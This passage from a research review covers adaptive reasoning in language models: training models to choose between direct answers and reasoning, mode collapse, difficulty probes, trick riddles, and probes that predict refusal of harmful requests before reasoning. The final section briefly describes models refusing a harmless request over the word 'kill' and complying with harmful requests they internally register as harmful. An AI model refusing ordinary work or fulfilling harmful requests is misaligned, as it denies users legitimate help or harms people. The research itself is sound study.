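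The mix of training questions also affects how much the model can learn. On the training questions that Kim and colleagues class as easy, Qwen3-8B is right 91% of the time in direct mode and 93% with reasoning. On the hard ones, it is right 11% and 54% of the time. If a batch contained equal numbers of two kinds of question with exactly these averages, the easy ones would score +1 in both modes and the hard ones −1 in both. If the model started out equally likely to choose either mode, the update would favor neither mode on either kind of question, even though reasoning raises accuracy on the hard ones by 43 points. Real questions vary around these averages, and the model has to learn from that variation.

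### Collapse into one mode

The most common failure in this kind of training is mode collapse, in which the model stops using one of its modes. The model then produces no more examples in that mode, so training can't reveal the cases where that mode would do better.

Models naturally collapse into reasoning when the reward counts only accuracy. Most methods build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more probable. Long reasoning is the most accurate format on average, so it earns the most reward and gradually displaces the others. *ARM* found that plain GRPO produced long reasoning on every task. *ARM2* (2025), a later model with five formats, likewise reports that a fine-tuned model and a GRPO model each used only one format.

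*ARM* prevents this by raising the reward for rare formats. If seven of eight answers use long reasoning and one is direct, *ARM* initially multiplies the reward for a correct direct answer by 8 and for a correct long one by 8/7. The multipliers shrink to 1 as training proceeds. With this change, the model reached similar accuracy with answers about half as long.

Fang and colleagues identify a different cause. GRPO averages the training signal over all the tokens in an answer, but only the first token decides whether the model reasons. That token gets about 1/500 of the weight in a 500-token answer without reasoning, and about 1/10,000 in a 10,000-token answer with reasoning. The signal about whether to reason is weak in both cases, but about 20 times weaker when the model reasoned. Thinkless therefore gives the first token a weight of 1/1,000, whatever the length of the answer.

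*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports more evidence of this dilution. With no extra weight on the first token, the balance between the two modes barely changed during training. Multiplying the token's weight by 10 produced stable selective reasoning. A larger multiplier made the model commit to reasoning too early on problems it could have solved without reasoning.

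They also explain how a reward for brevity can cause collapse in the other direction. Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times, twice directly and twice after reasoning, and receives a reward of 1.1 for each direct answer and 1 for each reasoned one. The average is 1.05, so after standardisation the direct answers score +1 and the reasoned ones −1. The update then makes the correct reasoning less probable, as it would if the reasoning were wrong. Xu and colleagues standardise the correctness scores before adding a bonus to correct direct answers. The direct answers would then score slightly above zero and the reasoned ones exactly zero, so the model would still learn to prefer direct mode for this question without unlearning how to reason.

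AdaptThink forces half of the attempts into each mode, as do Kim and colleagues. This keeps the model trying both modes during training, which deals with the lack of examples but not with every other cause. The model may still stop using one of them afterwards.

### Thinking rates in mathematics

Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning gives the clearest sign that it teaches some selectivity. The table gives thinking rates after the initial fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. The first three models come from Kim and colleagues, and the last from Xu and colleagues.

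| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70% → 32% | 73% → 94% | 76% → 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% → 25% | 59% → 56% | 59% → 53% |
| Exaone4-1.2B | 41% → 26% | 40% → 22% | 49% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 22% | 58% → 88% | 60% → 90% |

After fine-tuning alone, the models reasoned almost as often on MATH500 as on the much harder AIME problems. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-7B reasoned much more often on AIME than on MATH500, and Qwen3-8B moderately more often. Exaone4-1.2B simply learned to reason less everywhere. It reasoned slightly less often on AIME than on MATH500, although reasoning helped it far more on AIME.

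After training, Xu and colleagues' model answered 77.6% of the MATH500 problems without reasoning first, but only 12.5% and 9.6% of the problems in the two AIME sets. It scored an average of 3.6 points higher than a version that always reasoned, and used 44% fewer tokens. Part of this improvement may be unrelated to when the model reasons, because the reinforcement learning also trained its answers.

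The same problem affects When2Think, the method of Shim and colleagues. It gives correct answers a bonus of up to 5%, which is largest for direct answers and shrinks as the reasoning gets longer, especially on questions that the original model usually solved. On MATH500, the trained model reasoned about around 20% of the easiest problems (Level 1) and over 70% of the hardest (Level 5). On both AIME sets it reasoned about every problem. But a variant trained without a direct mode solved slightly more AIME 2024 problems within three attempts, 57.3% against 56.0%. The gain in accuracy over the original model therefore came mostly from better reasoning, while direct mode mainly saved tokens on easier problems.

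Kim and colleagues' results are a cleaner test of the decision whether to reason, because their reinforcement learning does not change the answers, but they are much less impressive. Qwen3-8B averaged 62.0% over the three sets, compared with 78.6% when it always reasoned, and saved only 23% of the tokens.

The first token is more useful for the easier task of finding a few problems that don't need reasoning. The small model in the threshold test described earlier was R1-1.5B, which was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Kim and colleagues tested it before the reinforcement learning stage. The model answered 62 MATH500 problems directly and got 94% of them right, so its first token was already a fairly good guide to which problems were easy. Its overall score was 83.8%, practically the same as the 83.6% it reached when it always reasoned. When it answered 155 problems directly, its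 score fell to 82.2%.

Kim and colleagues also claim that their method needs only about 2% of AdaptThink's training compute, a figure they calculated with a formula for an 8-billion-parameter model rather than measured. Most of the reduction comes from using less data, since they assume 1,000 questions for their reinforcement learning and 40,000 for AdaptThink's. Under the same formula, updating only the first token instead of every token on the same data reduces compute by 44%, from 18,432 units to 10,241. They also assume 8,000 fine-tuning examples, the number used for a lighter version of the method. With the 40,000 examples used for most of the models in their main results, the total is about 7% of AdaptThink's.

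When trained with equal compute, a version of R1-1.5B that updated every token still reasoned on about 90% of MATH500 problems and scored 80.8%, while a version that updated only the first token reasoned on about 43% and scored 80.4%. First-token training therefore seems a good choice for developers with little compute. With its full budget, however, AdaptThink scored 82.0% while reasoning on 23% of the problems, compared with 77.6% and 21% for Kim and colleagues' main version. Some of that gap in accuracy probably comes from their fine-tuning stage, which lowered the model's accuracy in reasoning mode from 83.2% to 75.1%.

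### Comparing the choice with a coin toss

If a model thinks more often on harder benchmarks, its first token must depend on the question and track, at least roughly, what people consider difficult. This doesn't prove that the model can identify which problems would benefit from reasoning, because it might only be recognising the style of a contest. AdaptThink, Thinkless, When2Think and the method from Xu and colleagues all do their reinforcement learning mainly on a collection of about 40,000 problems that includes four decades of AIME questions. A model that learned to reason about anything worded like an AIME question would think much more often on AIME than on MATH500 without assessing whether any individual problem would benefit.

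One way to check is to compare the model with a coin toss. If a model chose at random but reasoned equally often, its expected accuracy would be

accuracy in direct mode + thinking rate × gain from reasoning.

A model that reasons only on the problems that need it should beat this. The table applies the formula to Kim and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B. For the mathematics sets, it uses each mode's accuracy before training, which is fair because training lowered these accuracies by only about a point on average. For the last row, which averages a programming benchmark and a science benchmark, it uses the accuracies after training.

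| Problems | Thinking rate | Coin toss | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 25% | 87.2% | 90.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 56% | 53.0% | 52.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 53% | 44.2% | 42.5% |
| Programming and science | 61% | 46.5% | 45.4% |

The model beat the coin toss by about 3 points on MATH500, where the problems range from simple to fairly hard, but did no better than chance within either AIME set. It had learned to reason more often on AIME than on MATH500, but apparently not which AIME problems to reason about. The smaller Exaone4-1.2B beat the coin toss by about 5 points on both AIME sets, although some of that gain may come from better direct answers after training.

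The threshold results support the same conclusion. At the most cautious setting Kim and colleagues tested, the trained Qwen3-8B answered directly only when its probability of choosing direct mode was at least 0.90. Averaged over the three mathematics sets, it still answered 40% of the problems directly and scored 63.0%, whereas reasoning about every problem would have given 77.3%. Reasoning would therefore have added about 36 points on average on the problems it answered directly, close to the average gain of 35 over all the problems. Many of them were missed cases, and the model's confidence in direct mode did not help identify them.

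An example from R1-1.5B shows how such a case can look easy. Asked how many distinct arrangements there are of the letters of MISSISSIPPI, the model chose direct mode and answered 11!, or nearly 40 million, which would be right if all eleven letters were different. In reasoning mode, it accounted for the repeated letters and got the correct answer, 34,650. The question is short and familiar, and it has an obvious wrong answer, like ten cents in the bat-and-ball problem.

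Other methods may do better than Kim and colleagues' at telling problems apart. Fang and colleagues compared Thinkless with a router that chose at random whether to reason. On MATH500, the router reasoned 48% of the time and scored 76.1%, while Thinkless reasoned 52% of the time and scored 81.8%. Thinkless also trains the model's answers, which may account for part of its lead. In Shim and colleagues' tests on olympiad problems, the When2Think model answered about 15% directly and solved 90.5% of those within three attempts, compared with 57.5% of the ones it reasoned about. So it can find easy problems within a hard set. Knowing that a problem is easy justifies skipping the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model reasons about the right ones among the rest. To show that, the researchers would have to run each problem in both modes and compare how much reasoning helped.

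### Science, code and tool calls

Kim and colleagues trained models only on mathematics, then tested them on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The thinking rate is in brackets.

| Model | Programming: always reasons | Programming: trained | Science: always reasons | Science: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone4-1.2B | 42.2% | 36.7% (62%) | 50.8% | 41.7% (35%) |
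| Qwen3-8B | 49.5% | 35.4% (55%) | 58.8% | 55.4% (67%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.1% | 54.4% (87%) | 66.2% | 65.0% (98%) |

All three models lost accuracy on both benchmarks. Qwen3-8B lost 14 points on programming, where it skipped reasoning on nearly half the problems. The largest model still reasoned almost every time, so it lost little accuracy but also saved little reasoning. Its thinking rate had hardly changed since the fine-tuning stage. Kim and colleagues say that a good rule for when to reason depends on the dataset.

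The details of training also affect how often a model reasons. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with a lighter method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, the model reasoned on 96% of the science questions instead of 67%, but its thinking rate on AIME 2024 fell from 56% to 38%. Both versions were trained on the same kind of mathematics. The thinking rate on unfamiliar material may therefore depend partly on incidental details of training, and a developer would have to measure it for each new model.

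Xu and colleagues had a better result on the science questions. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 31% of them directly. It scored 50.4%, compared with 47.5% for the version that always reasoned, and used half as many tokens. By contrast, the When2Think model learned to skip reasoning on some mathematics questions but rarely did so in other subjects. Shim and colleagues tested it on 1,300 questions from 13 disciplines. It reasoned on 64% of the easy mathematics questions and 70% of the hard ones, compared with 97% and 99% outside mathematics.

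When2Think's failure to transfer is the less worrying kind for safety. A model that reasons by default on unfamiliar material wastes tokens, but one that continues to skip reasoning there may miss cases it was never trained on. It would still be unwise to rely on the safer outcome, because Kim and colleagues' models were also trained only on mathematics, and two of them skipped reasoning on a large share of the programming problems.

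In *Ada-RS*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) at PayPal trained a model on work closer to what a business would give it. Their version of Qwen3-8B handled simulated conversations with online shoppers. At each step it had to call the right tool, such as a product search or an account lookup, with the right details. Many of these steps are routine, so skipping reasoning on them could save a lot of waiting.

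Simple training methods did not produce a useful trigger for reasoning. Fine-tuning on a mixture of 75% reasoned and 25% direct examples gave a model that reasoned about half the time. It had the highest accuracy of all the methods but also wrote the longest outputs. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. They ranked correct answers above wrong ones and shorter correct answers above longer ones, but the model still reasoned every time.

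Their own method scores each answer by

1 if the tool call is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.01 × success rate × number of sentences of reasoning.

The success rate is the share of the model's attempts at that request that were correct. Twenty sentences of reasoning therefore lower the score by 0.20 on a request that the model always gets right, but by 0.05 on one that it gets right a quarter of the time. The software then keeps mainly the pairs with a large difference in score. With these two changes alone, the model still reasoned every time, and its accuracy was 63.8%. The researchers had to add a term that directly rewards the model for reproducing the preferred answer. The final version reasoned on 6.1% of steps, made the correct call on 89.2%, and wrote an average of 88 tokens instead of 452.

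Such a low thinking rate may be right for shopping requests, but it may also mean that the model skips reasoning in some cases that need it. The model made the wrong call on 10.8% of steps. Even if it got every step it reasoned about wrong, it made the wrong call without reasoning on at least 4.7% of all steps.

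## How a model can tell that a problem is hard or unfamiliar

A trigger that runs before any reasoning can use only the request and the network's internal activity, while one that runs later can also use the reasoning so far.

### Difficulty in the model's internal state

The simplest signal is the probability of the model's first token, but this was unreliable in Kim and colleagues' tests. A single token may leave out much of what the network has computed, so researchers look for further signals with a probe, a small formula that takes the network's internal activity as its input.

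To build a linear probe, researchers run the model on several hundred questions of known difficulty and record its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, just before it writes anything. They then fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum predicts the difficulty, and test the formula on new questions. The probe is too simple to solve the problems itself, so if it predicts well, the activations already contained information about difficulty.

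Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models. The best probes ranked problems from an American school mathematics contest by difficulty in nearly the same order as students' results did, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be the same order and 0 no relationship). The correlation was 0.81 for programming contests but only 0.58 for the GSM8K word problems, whose difficulty ratings come from the failures of language models instead of people. The source of the ratings may not explain the lower figure, because school word problems may just be harder to rank.

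In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by using the same contest problems for two probes. One predicted how hard students found each problem, and the other predicted how often the model would solve it. The table gives the probes' rank correlations, along with those of a simple formula that uses only the words in the question.

| Model | Difficulty for people: probe | Difficulty for people: words only | Model's own success: probe | Model's own success: words only |
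|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The activations thus predict how hard people find a problem much better than they predict whether the model will solve it, although a trigger for explicit reasoning needs to predict the model's success. Predictions of success also get worse as the model reasons more, which makes sense because success then depends partly on what happens during the reasoning. Some of the decline may come from measurement error, since the researchers estimated GPT-OSS's success rates from only five attempts per question.

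Predicting pass or fail is easier. The usual measure is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, the linear probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as GPT-OSS went from low to high reasoning, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A slightly more complex probe reached 0.76 at high reasoning, so some of the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't extract. On programming problems, the linear probe scored between 0.67 and 0.71 for GPT-OSS.

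GPT-OSS also reasoned at greater length about problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A model that allocates effort this way will waste tokens on those problems, and it may write little about a question that any adult could answer but that the model gets wrong.

To apply the decision rule, a trigger has to predict the success of each mode. Lugoloobi and colleagues did something close to this with a router that chose among five options, including GPT-OSS at each of its three reasoning levels. A separate probe predicted the success of each option, and the router picked the one with the highest

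predicted success − λ × cost,

where λ is the price put on computation. On the MATH problems, it matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS at high reasoning for about 70% less money. On AIME 2025 it did so for 37% less. Some of the savings came from finding one cheap model that was good enough for a whole set of problems. On GSM8K, for example, the router chose a small mathematics model that scored 94.5% for $0.34, while GPT-OSS at high reasoning scored 94.4% for $2.40.

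A trigger may not need to use the model's own activations. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that a predictor trained on the past results of many models predicted other models' correctness as well as its own, and did better than models trained to predict only their own correctness. The paper concludes that language models have little self-knowledge of this kind. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted a model's failures better than human difficulty ratings did, but those ratings are a weaker baseline than a predictor trained on models' past results.

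### Choosing a mode before any reasoning

Many early-stopping methods check after each step of reasoning whether the model has reasoned enough. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, point out that choosing between direct mode and reasoning mode is the same problem with less information, because the check comes before the first step. They tested whether six early-stopping methods still work when applied before any reasoning. In place of real reasoning, they gave the model an empty block or a ready-made thought such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking."

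Four of the methods prompt a model for a judgement in words, and three use the model's internal state. In the first group, FlashThink prompts a model to verify whether the reasoning so far is enough, PromptConf prompts for a confidence rating, and Dynasor-CoT prompts for an immediate answer and checks whether successive answers agree. Tan and colleagues added Pre-Judge, which prompts the model to decide whether the problem needs reasoning. In the second group, ProbeConf trains a small network on the model's activations. DEER has the model write a trial answer and averages the probabilities of its tokens, while Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over alternatives to those tokens. Two fixed policies, always reasoning and never reasoning, bring the total to nine.

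FlashThink never skipped reasoning. The table shows the other methods' results with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on MATH500 and the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The "coin toss" is again the accuracy expected from skipping reasoning at random as often as the method does.

| Method | MATH500: skipped reasoning | Correct | Coin toss | Science: skipped reasoning | Correct | Coin toss |
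|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 0% | 93.0% | – | 0% | 47.5% | – |
| Never reason | 100% | 78.0% | – | 100% | 19.2% | – |
| PromptConf | 77% | 82.6% | 81.5% | 55% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| Dynasor-CoT | 35% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 53% | 31.3% | 32.5% |
| Pre-Judge | 27% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 21% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| ProbeConf | 8% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 7% | 47.0% | 45.6% |
| DEER | 8% | 93.2% | 91.7% | 4% | 47.0% | 46.4% |
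| Entropy | 8% | 92.6% | 91.7% | 27% | 48.0% | 39.9% |

On the science questions, where skipping reasoning hurt results most, the methods that ask for a judgement in words scored below a coin toss by two to six questions out of 198, a gap that could be chance. The methods that use the internal state beat the coin toss on both sets, though mostly by less than two points. The only large gain was entropy's eight-point lead on the science questions.

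These results overstate how well the internal methods work, because Tan and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing which worked best. A developer has to choose a threshold in advance, and the best one varied unpredictably between models and tasks. Across the whole range of thresholds, every method beat random choice on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but on the 7-billion model even the best method sometimes did worse than random. ProbeConf's 6.7-point gain on AIME 2025 probably came from a single problem, since all the AIME scores are multiples of one fifteenth.

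Telling the largest model, which had 32 billion parameters, to skip reasoning made little difference. It averaged 3,550 tokens on MATH500 instead of 3,462, and 13,933 on AIME 2025 instead of 11,155. The researchers suspect that it restarted its reasoning in the answer. Telling such a model to skip reasoning saves no tokens even when the problem is easy, though it does little harm when the problem is hard.

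### Estimating difficulty during reasoning

The idea of letting a network decide how long to compute is older than reasoning models. In 2016, Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. His networks could update their internal state several times before moving on to the next item. After each update n, the network produced a halting value hₙ between 0 and 1, and it stopped at the first update N where

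h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N ≥ 1 − ε,

with ε a small constant. The remainder R is 1 minus the sum of all the halting values before the last. If the values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the network stops after the third update, and R is 0.5. The output is an average over the updates, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Training minimised

prediction error + τ × (N + R),

so each additional update had to reduce the error by enough to justify its price, τ. This is close to the decision rule, except that the network paid for updates to its internal state instead of written tokens.

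*DyCon* applies a similar idea to written reasoning without retraining the model:

1. **Collecting examples.** The model reasons about 600 mathematics problems. At the end of each paragraph, the researchers record its activations and the number of reasoning tokens still to come.
2. **Fitting an estimate.** They fit a linear formula that predicts the remaining length from the activations, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. They treat this number, d, as the current difficulty.
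3. **Adjusting the reasoning.** On a new problem, the software recalculates d after each paragraph. It then lowers the scores of words such as "wait", which tend to begin another round of checking. The lower the value of d, the larger the reduction.

If a word's score is m above the average for the vocabulary, the software reduces that score by (1 − d) × m when d is below a threshold and by (1 − d) × √m when d is above it. If m is 9 and d is 0.2, below the threshold, the reduction is 7.2, which cuts the odds of "wait" against an ordinary word by a factor of about 1,300. If d is instead 0.8, above the threshold, the reduction is 0.6, and the odds fall by less than half. The model can therefore still check its work when much seems to remain, but rarely does so when it is nearly finished.

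Here are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model of the same type that Tan and colleagues used.

| Problems | Usual: correct | Usual: tokens | *DyCon*: correct | *DyCon*: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6% | 1,214 | 91.1% | 880 |
| MATH500 | 92.0% | 3,955 | 92.0% | 3,216 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 13,008 | 53.3% | 10,906 |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 15,245 | 36.7% | 12,415 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 38.4% | 7,518 | 47.0% | 5,304 |
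| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 57.5% | 8,504 | 57.0% | 8,061 |

The method used 5% to 29% fewer tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. The large gain on science may be specific to this model, since the other three models in the main tests gained two points or less.

When the researchers applied the same reduction throughout, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped to 33.3%. This suggests that varying the reduction with the estimate protects accuracy on hard problems. But the fixed reduction also cut more of the reasoning, to 7,738 tokens, which may explain part of the loss. A version that used the spread of the next-token probabilities instead of the activations kept its accuracy on AIME 2024 but saved only about half as many tokens.

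An estimate made during reasoning can correct a poor first guess. Suppose a model initially underestimates the difficulty of counting the ways to arrange the letters in MISSISSIPPI. If it starts reasoning anyway, it may list the letters, notice the repeated ones and keep going. If it skips reasoning, it may answer without ever noticing them. Overestimating the difficulty is less serious because it only adds a paragraph or two of reasoning before the model lowers its estimate.

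As a compromise, a model could write a few lines about every request before deciding whether to reason further. At $20 per million tokens, writing 50 tokens for each of 1,000,000 requests would cost $1,000, the same as full reasoning of 1,000 tokens on a random 5% of requests. This would help only where the first lines expose the problem. They might well do so for repeated letters, but for the café plan they might only praise it.

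*DyCon*'s estimate also measures how much reasoning is likely to follow, not how likely the model is to fail, so a long estimate would lead the model to continue even on hopeless problems. For example, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 always multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly but almost always failed beyond twelve digits, where it should give up. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses the model's activations during reasoning to predict whether the answer will eventually be correct, so that the model can abandon a failing attempt.

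Reasoning length is an especially poor guide when comparing attempts at the same question. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions need more reasoning, but that shorter attempts at the same question do better. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that accuracy on several AIME problems rose with reasoning length and then fell. A long attempt may therefore mean that the problem is hard or that the model has gone wrong. A single token limit for all questions would cut off some useful reasoning and still allow some harmful reasoning.

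### Novelty and difficulty

Most of these tests used familiar kinds of problems, where a measure of difficulty may work only because the model has seen many similar examples. The table separates novelty from how hard a problem looks.

| | Looks easy | Looks hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Adding 7 and 5 | Multiplying two thirty-digit numbers |
| **Unfamiliar** | Deciding whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away | A long calculation in a newly invented number system |

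Training works best for familiar cases. Xu and colleagues' model, for instance, reasoned more often at the higher difficulty levels of MATH500. An unfamiliar problem that looks hard can still activate the trigger, if the trigger's estimate of difficulty works on new material. The car wash question is harder to catch because it is new but seems to have an obvious answer.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues used mazes to separate novelty from difficulty in *Performative Thinking?* (2025). They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes made by one algorithm, along with the steps a standard search program took to solve them. The number of steps is an exact measure of difficulty. On new mazes of the same type, the model wrote longer reasoning when the search needed more steps. On mazes made in a different style, this relationship disappeared, and *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a correlation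 of 0.02 between reasoning length and difficulty.

Palod and colleagues also tried 100 empty grids, where the model only had to get from start to finish. It found a valid path in 5 of them and sometimes kept writing until it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. Empty grids are trivial for a person but were unfamiliar to this model. The researchers argue that in large models, too, the length of the reasoning reflects how close a problem is to the training data, but they didn't measure this. A model that has seen only one style of maze may generalise much worse than one trained on a large share of the internet.

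Tests of probes on new material have given mixed results. In *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), a probe trained on general trivia questions predicted whether answers would be correct on quite different sets of knowledge questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the method was much weaker on school mathematics. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that difficulty probes trained in one language work well in others. The probe in *Knowing When to Quit* transferred between school word problems and olympiad problems, but both are mathematics. *DyCon* provides better evidence of transfer across subjects, since its formula was fitted only to mathematics and still saved tokens on science, programming and trivia.

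*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for whether an answer is correct don't transfer reliably to markedly different tasks, even when researchers combined several probes. Transfer may also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes in three models with a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome. The Llama model's probe kept 81% of its advantage over the baseline on new sets of questions. The Gemma model's probe had the largest advantage on the questions it was trained on, but did worse than the baseline on new sets. The Qwen model's probe had little advantage to begin with and lost it. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe that works well on test questions will also work on users' requests.

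Outside mathematics, too, a correct warning of difficulty may call for less reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what other people believe or intend. On these hard questions, longer reasoning went with more failures. Limiting reasoning tokens reduced the problem, and moderate reasoning worked best. Ambiguity seems to have led models to search more and more widely and abandon good answers.

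### Unfamiliar problems that look easy

Reworded riddles show how closely an unfamiliar problem can resemble a familiar one. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so the answer is that three days have passed. They made 30 pairs of original and reworded riddles and gave them to nine models and 100 people.

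| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. A model was more likely to get an altered riddle wrong if it could reproduce the original from memory. A trigger that measured novelty by wording would probably miss these riddles, because they differ from well-known text by only a few words. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same pattern with 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. Models confidently gave memorised solutions that no longer fit.

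The car wash question became popular online in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made seven open models answer a similar question immediately and compared the probabilities of the two replies. Six gave walking the higher probability, with average odds from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1.

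At a threshold of 0.90, a method like DEER, which skips reasoning when a trial answer has a high probability, would accept most of these answers. This follows from the odds, but Li and colleagues didn't test a trigger. They did find that the need to bring the car made every model less likely to answer "walk" than in a similar question about going for coffee, though usually not by enough to change the answer. So the missing condition does affect the network's computation, and a probe might be able to detect it.

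Newer models are better at such questions than the viral examples suggest. On 100 matched scenarios, with reasoning at its default setting, the five strongest models missed the hidden condition at most 4% of the time. They more often made the opposite mistake of applying a condition that wasn't there. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,145 trick questions, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. But they had selected and rewritten the questions until a strong reasoning model failed them, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use.

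A limited search found no test of whether a trigger or a difficulty probe responds to questions of this type. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning. The direct answers were often wrong, but the results don't show whether an adaptive model would have used extended reasoning on these questions.

Reasoning would not fix all of these errors either. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, avoided only 23.8% of Wu and colleagues' traps. When another model, GLM-5.1, recognised the problem with an impossible request, it still went along with the request 86.2% of the time. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on puzzles that had been changed to make them trivial. Even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. All the models did better when the same trivial puzzle had a different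 story, so the familiar wording caused at least some of the errors.

Reasoning can even create the error. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle in which the original pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A model without explicit reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth.

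## Whether harmful requests are noticed and whether reasoning changes the answer

A model that handles a request badly may have failed to detect a problem, or it may have detected the problem and proceeded anyway. Explicit reasoning could help in either case, but only if it changes what the model does. Most of the evidence concerns harmful requests, because researchers can collect requests that a model should refuse and count how often it refuses them.

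### The verdict at the first token

Ri and colleagues found that a model's refusals are predictable before it has reasoned. They tested four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on 2,500 harmful requests and up to 6,750 harmless ones. They chose harder sets of harmful requests because the models refused nearly everything in the standard ones. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers labelled it as one.

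The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict, from each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, whether the model would end up refusing. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and compliances weighted equally (the abstract gives only the top of this range). A second probe using only the first word of the reasoning did little or no better than guessing, so the information was in the network's activity but not yet in the text. The signal was weak while the model processed most of the request and rose sharply near the end of the request.

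An early verdict like this can mean that the model noticed the harm or that it decided without thinking. Suppose one person asks how to poison a colleague and another asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. If the model immediately refuses both, it is right about the first and had no need to reason, but it probably refused the second because of the word "kill". The probe would predict both refusals, because it predicts what the model will do, not whether the model has understood the request.

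An early decision to comply is just as ambiguous. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models appear to represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it at different points in the text. Harmless requests that the model refused did not register internally as harmful, while many harmful requests that it accepted did. In those accepted cases, the model had the relevant fact but gave it too little weight, like the model that deletes the messages about the lawsuit.

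A trigger for explicit reasoning that is based on the model's confidence in its planned reply would not fire when the model is confidently about to fulfil a harmful request. A trigger based on the harmfulness signal could still fire, if the signal covers that kind of harm.

### How much the rest of the reasoning matters

To find out whether later reasoning alters the verdict, Ri and colleagues had each model reason about a request eight times. They cut each attempt off at a fifth, two fifths and so on of its length, and generated eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of the eight answers that are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

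4q(1 − q).

This measure is 0 if all eight answers agree, 0.44 if one dissents and 1 if they split evenly. Tossing a coin for each answer would give 0.875 on average. The models averaged less than 0.2 after only a fifth of the reasoning, and even less later. The average would be 0.2 if somewhat fewer than half of the sets had one dissenting answer and the rest were unanimous.

So the last four fifths of the reasoning rarely changed whether the model refused. This test can't show whether the first fifth mattered, because the model always completed at least that much before answering.

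Real deliberation about safety was rare in these models, though the text of their reasoning often made it look more common. Ri and colleagues had three other language models label each sentence of the reasoning for 500 requests as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the attempts contained at least one change of direction. Most of these changes, 71% to 92% depending on the model, made no statistically significant difference to the final answer, and about three quarters of them came when at least 95% of the answers were already going the same way. When a change did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answer the way the text suggested.

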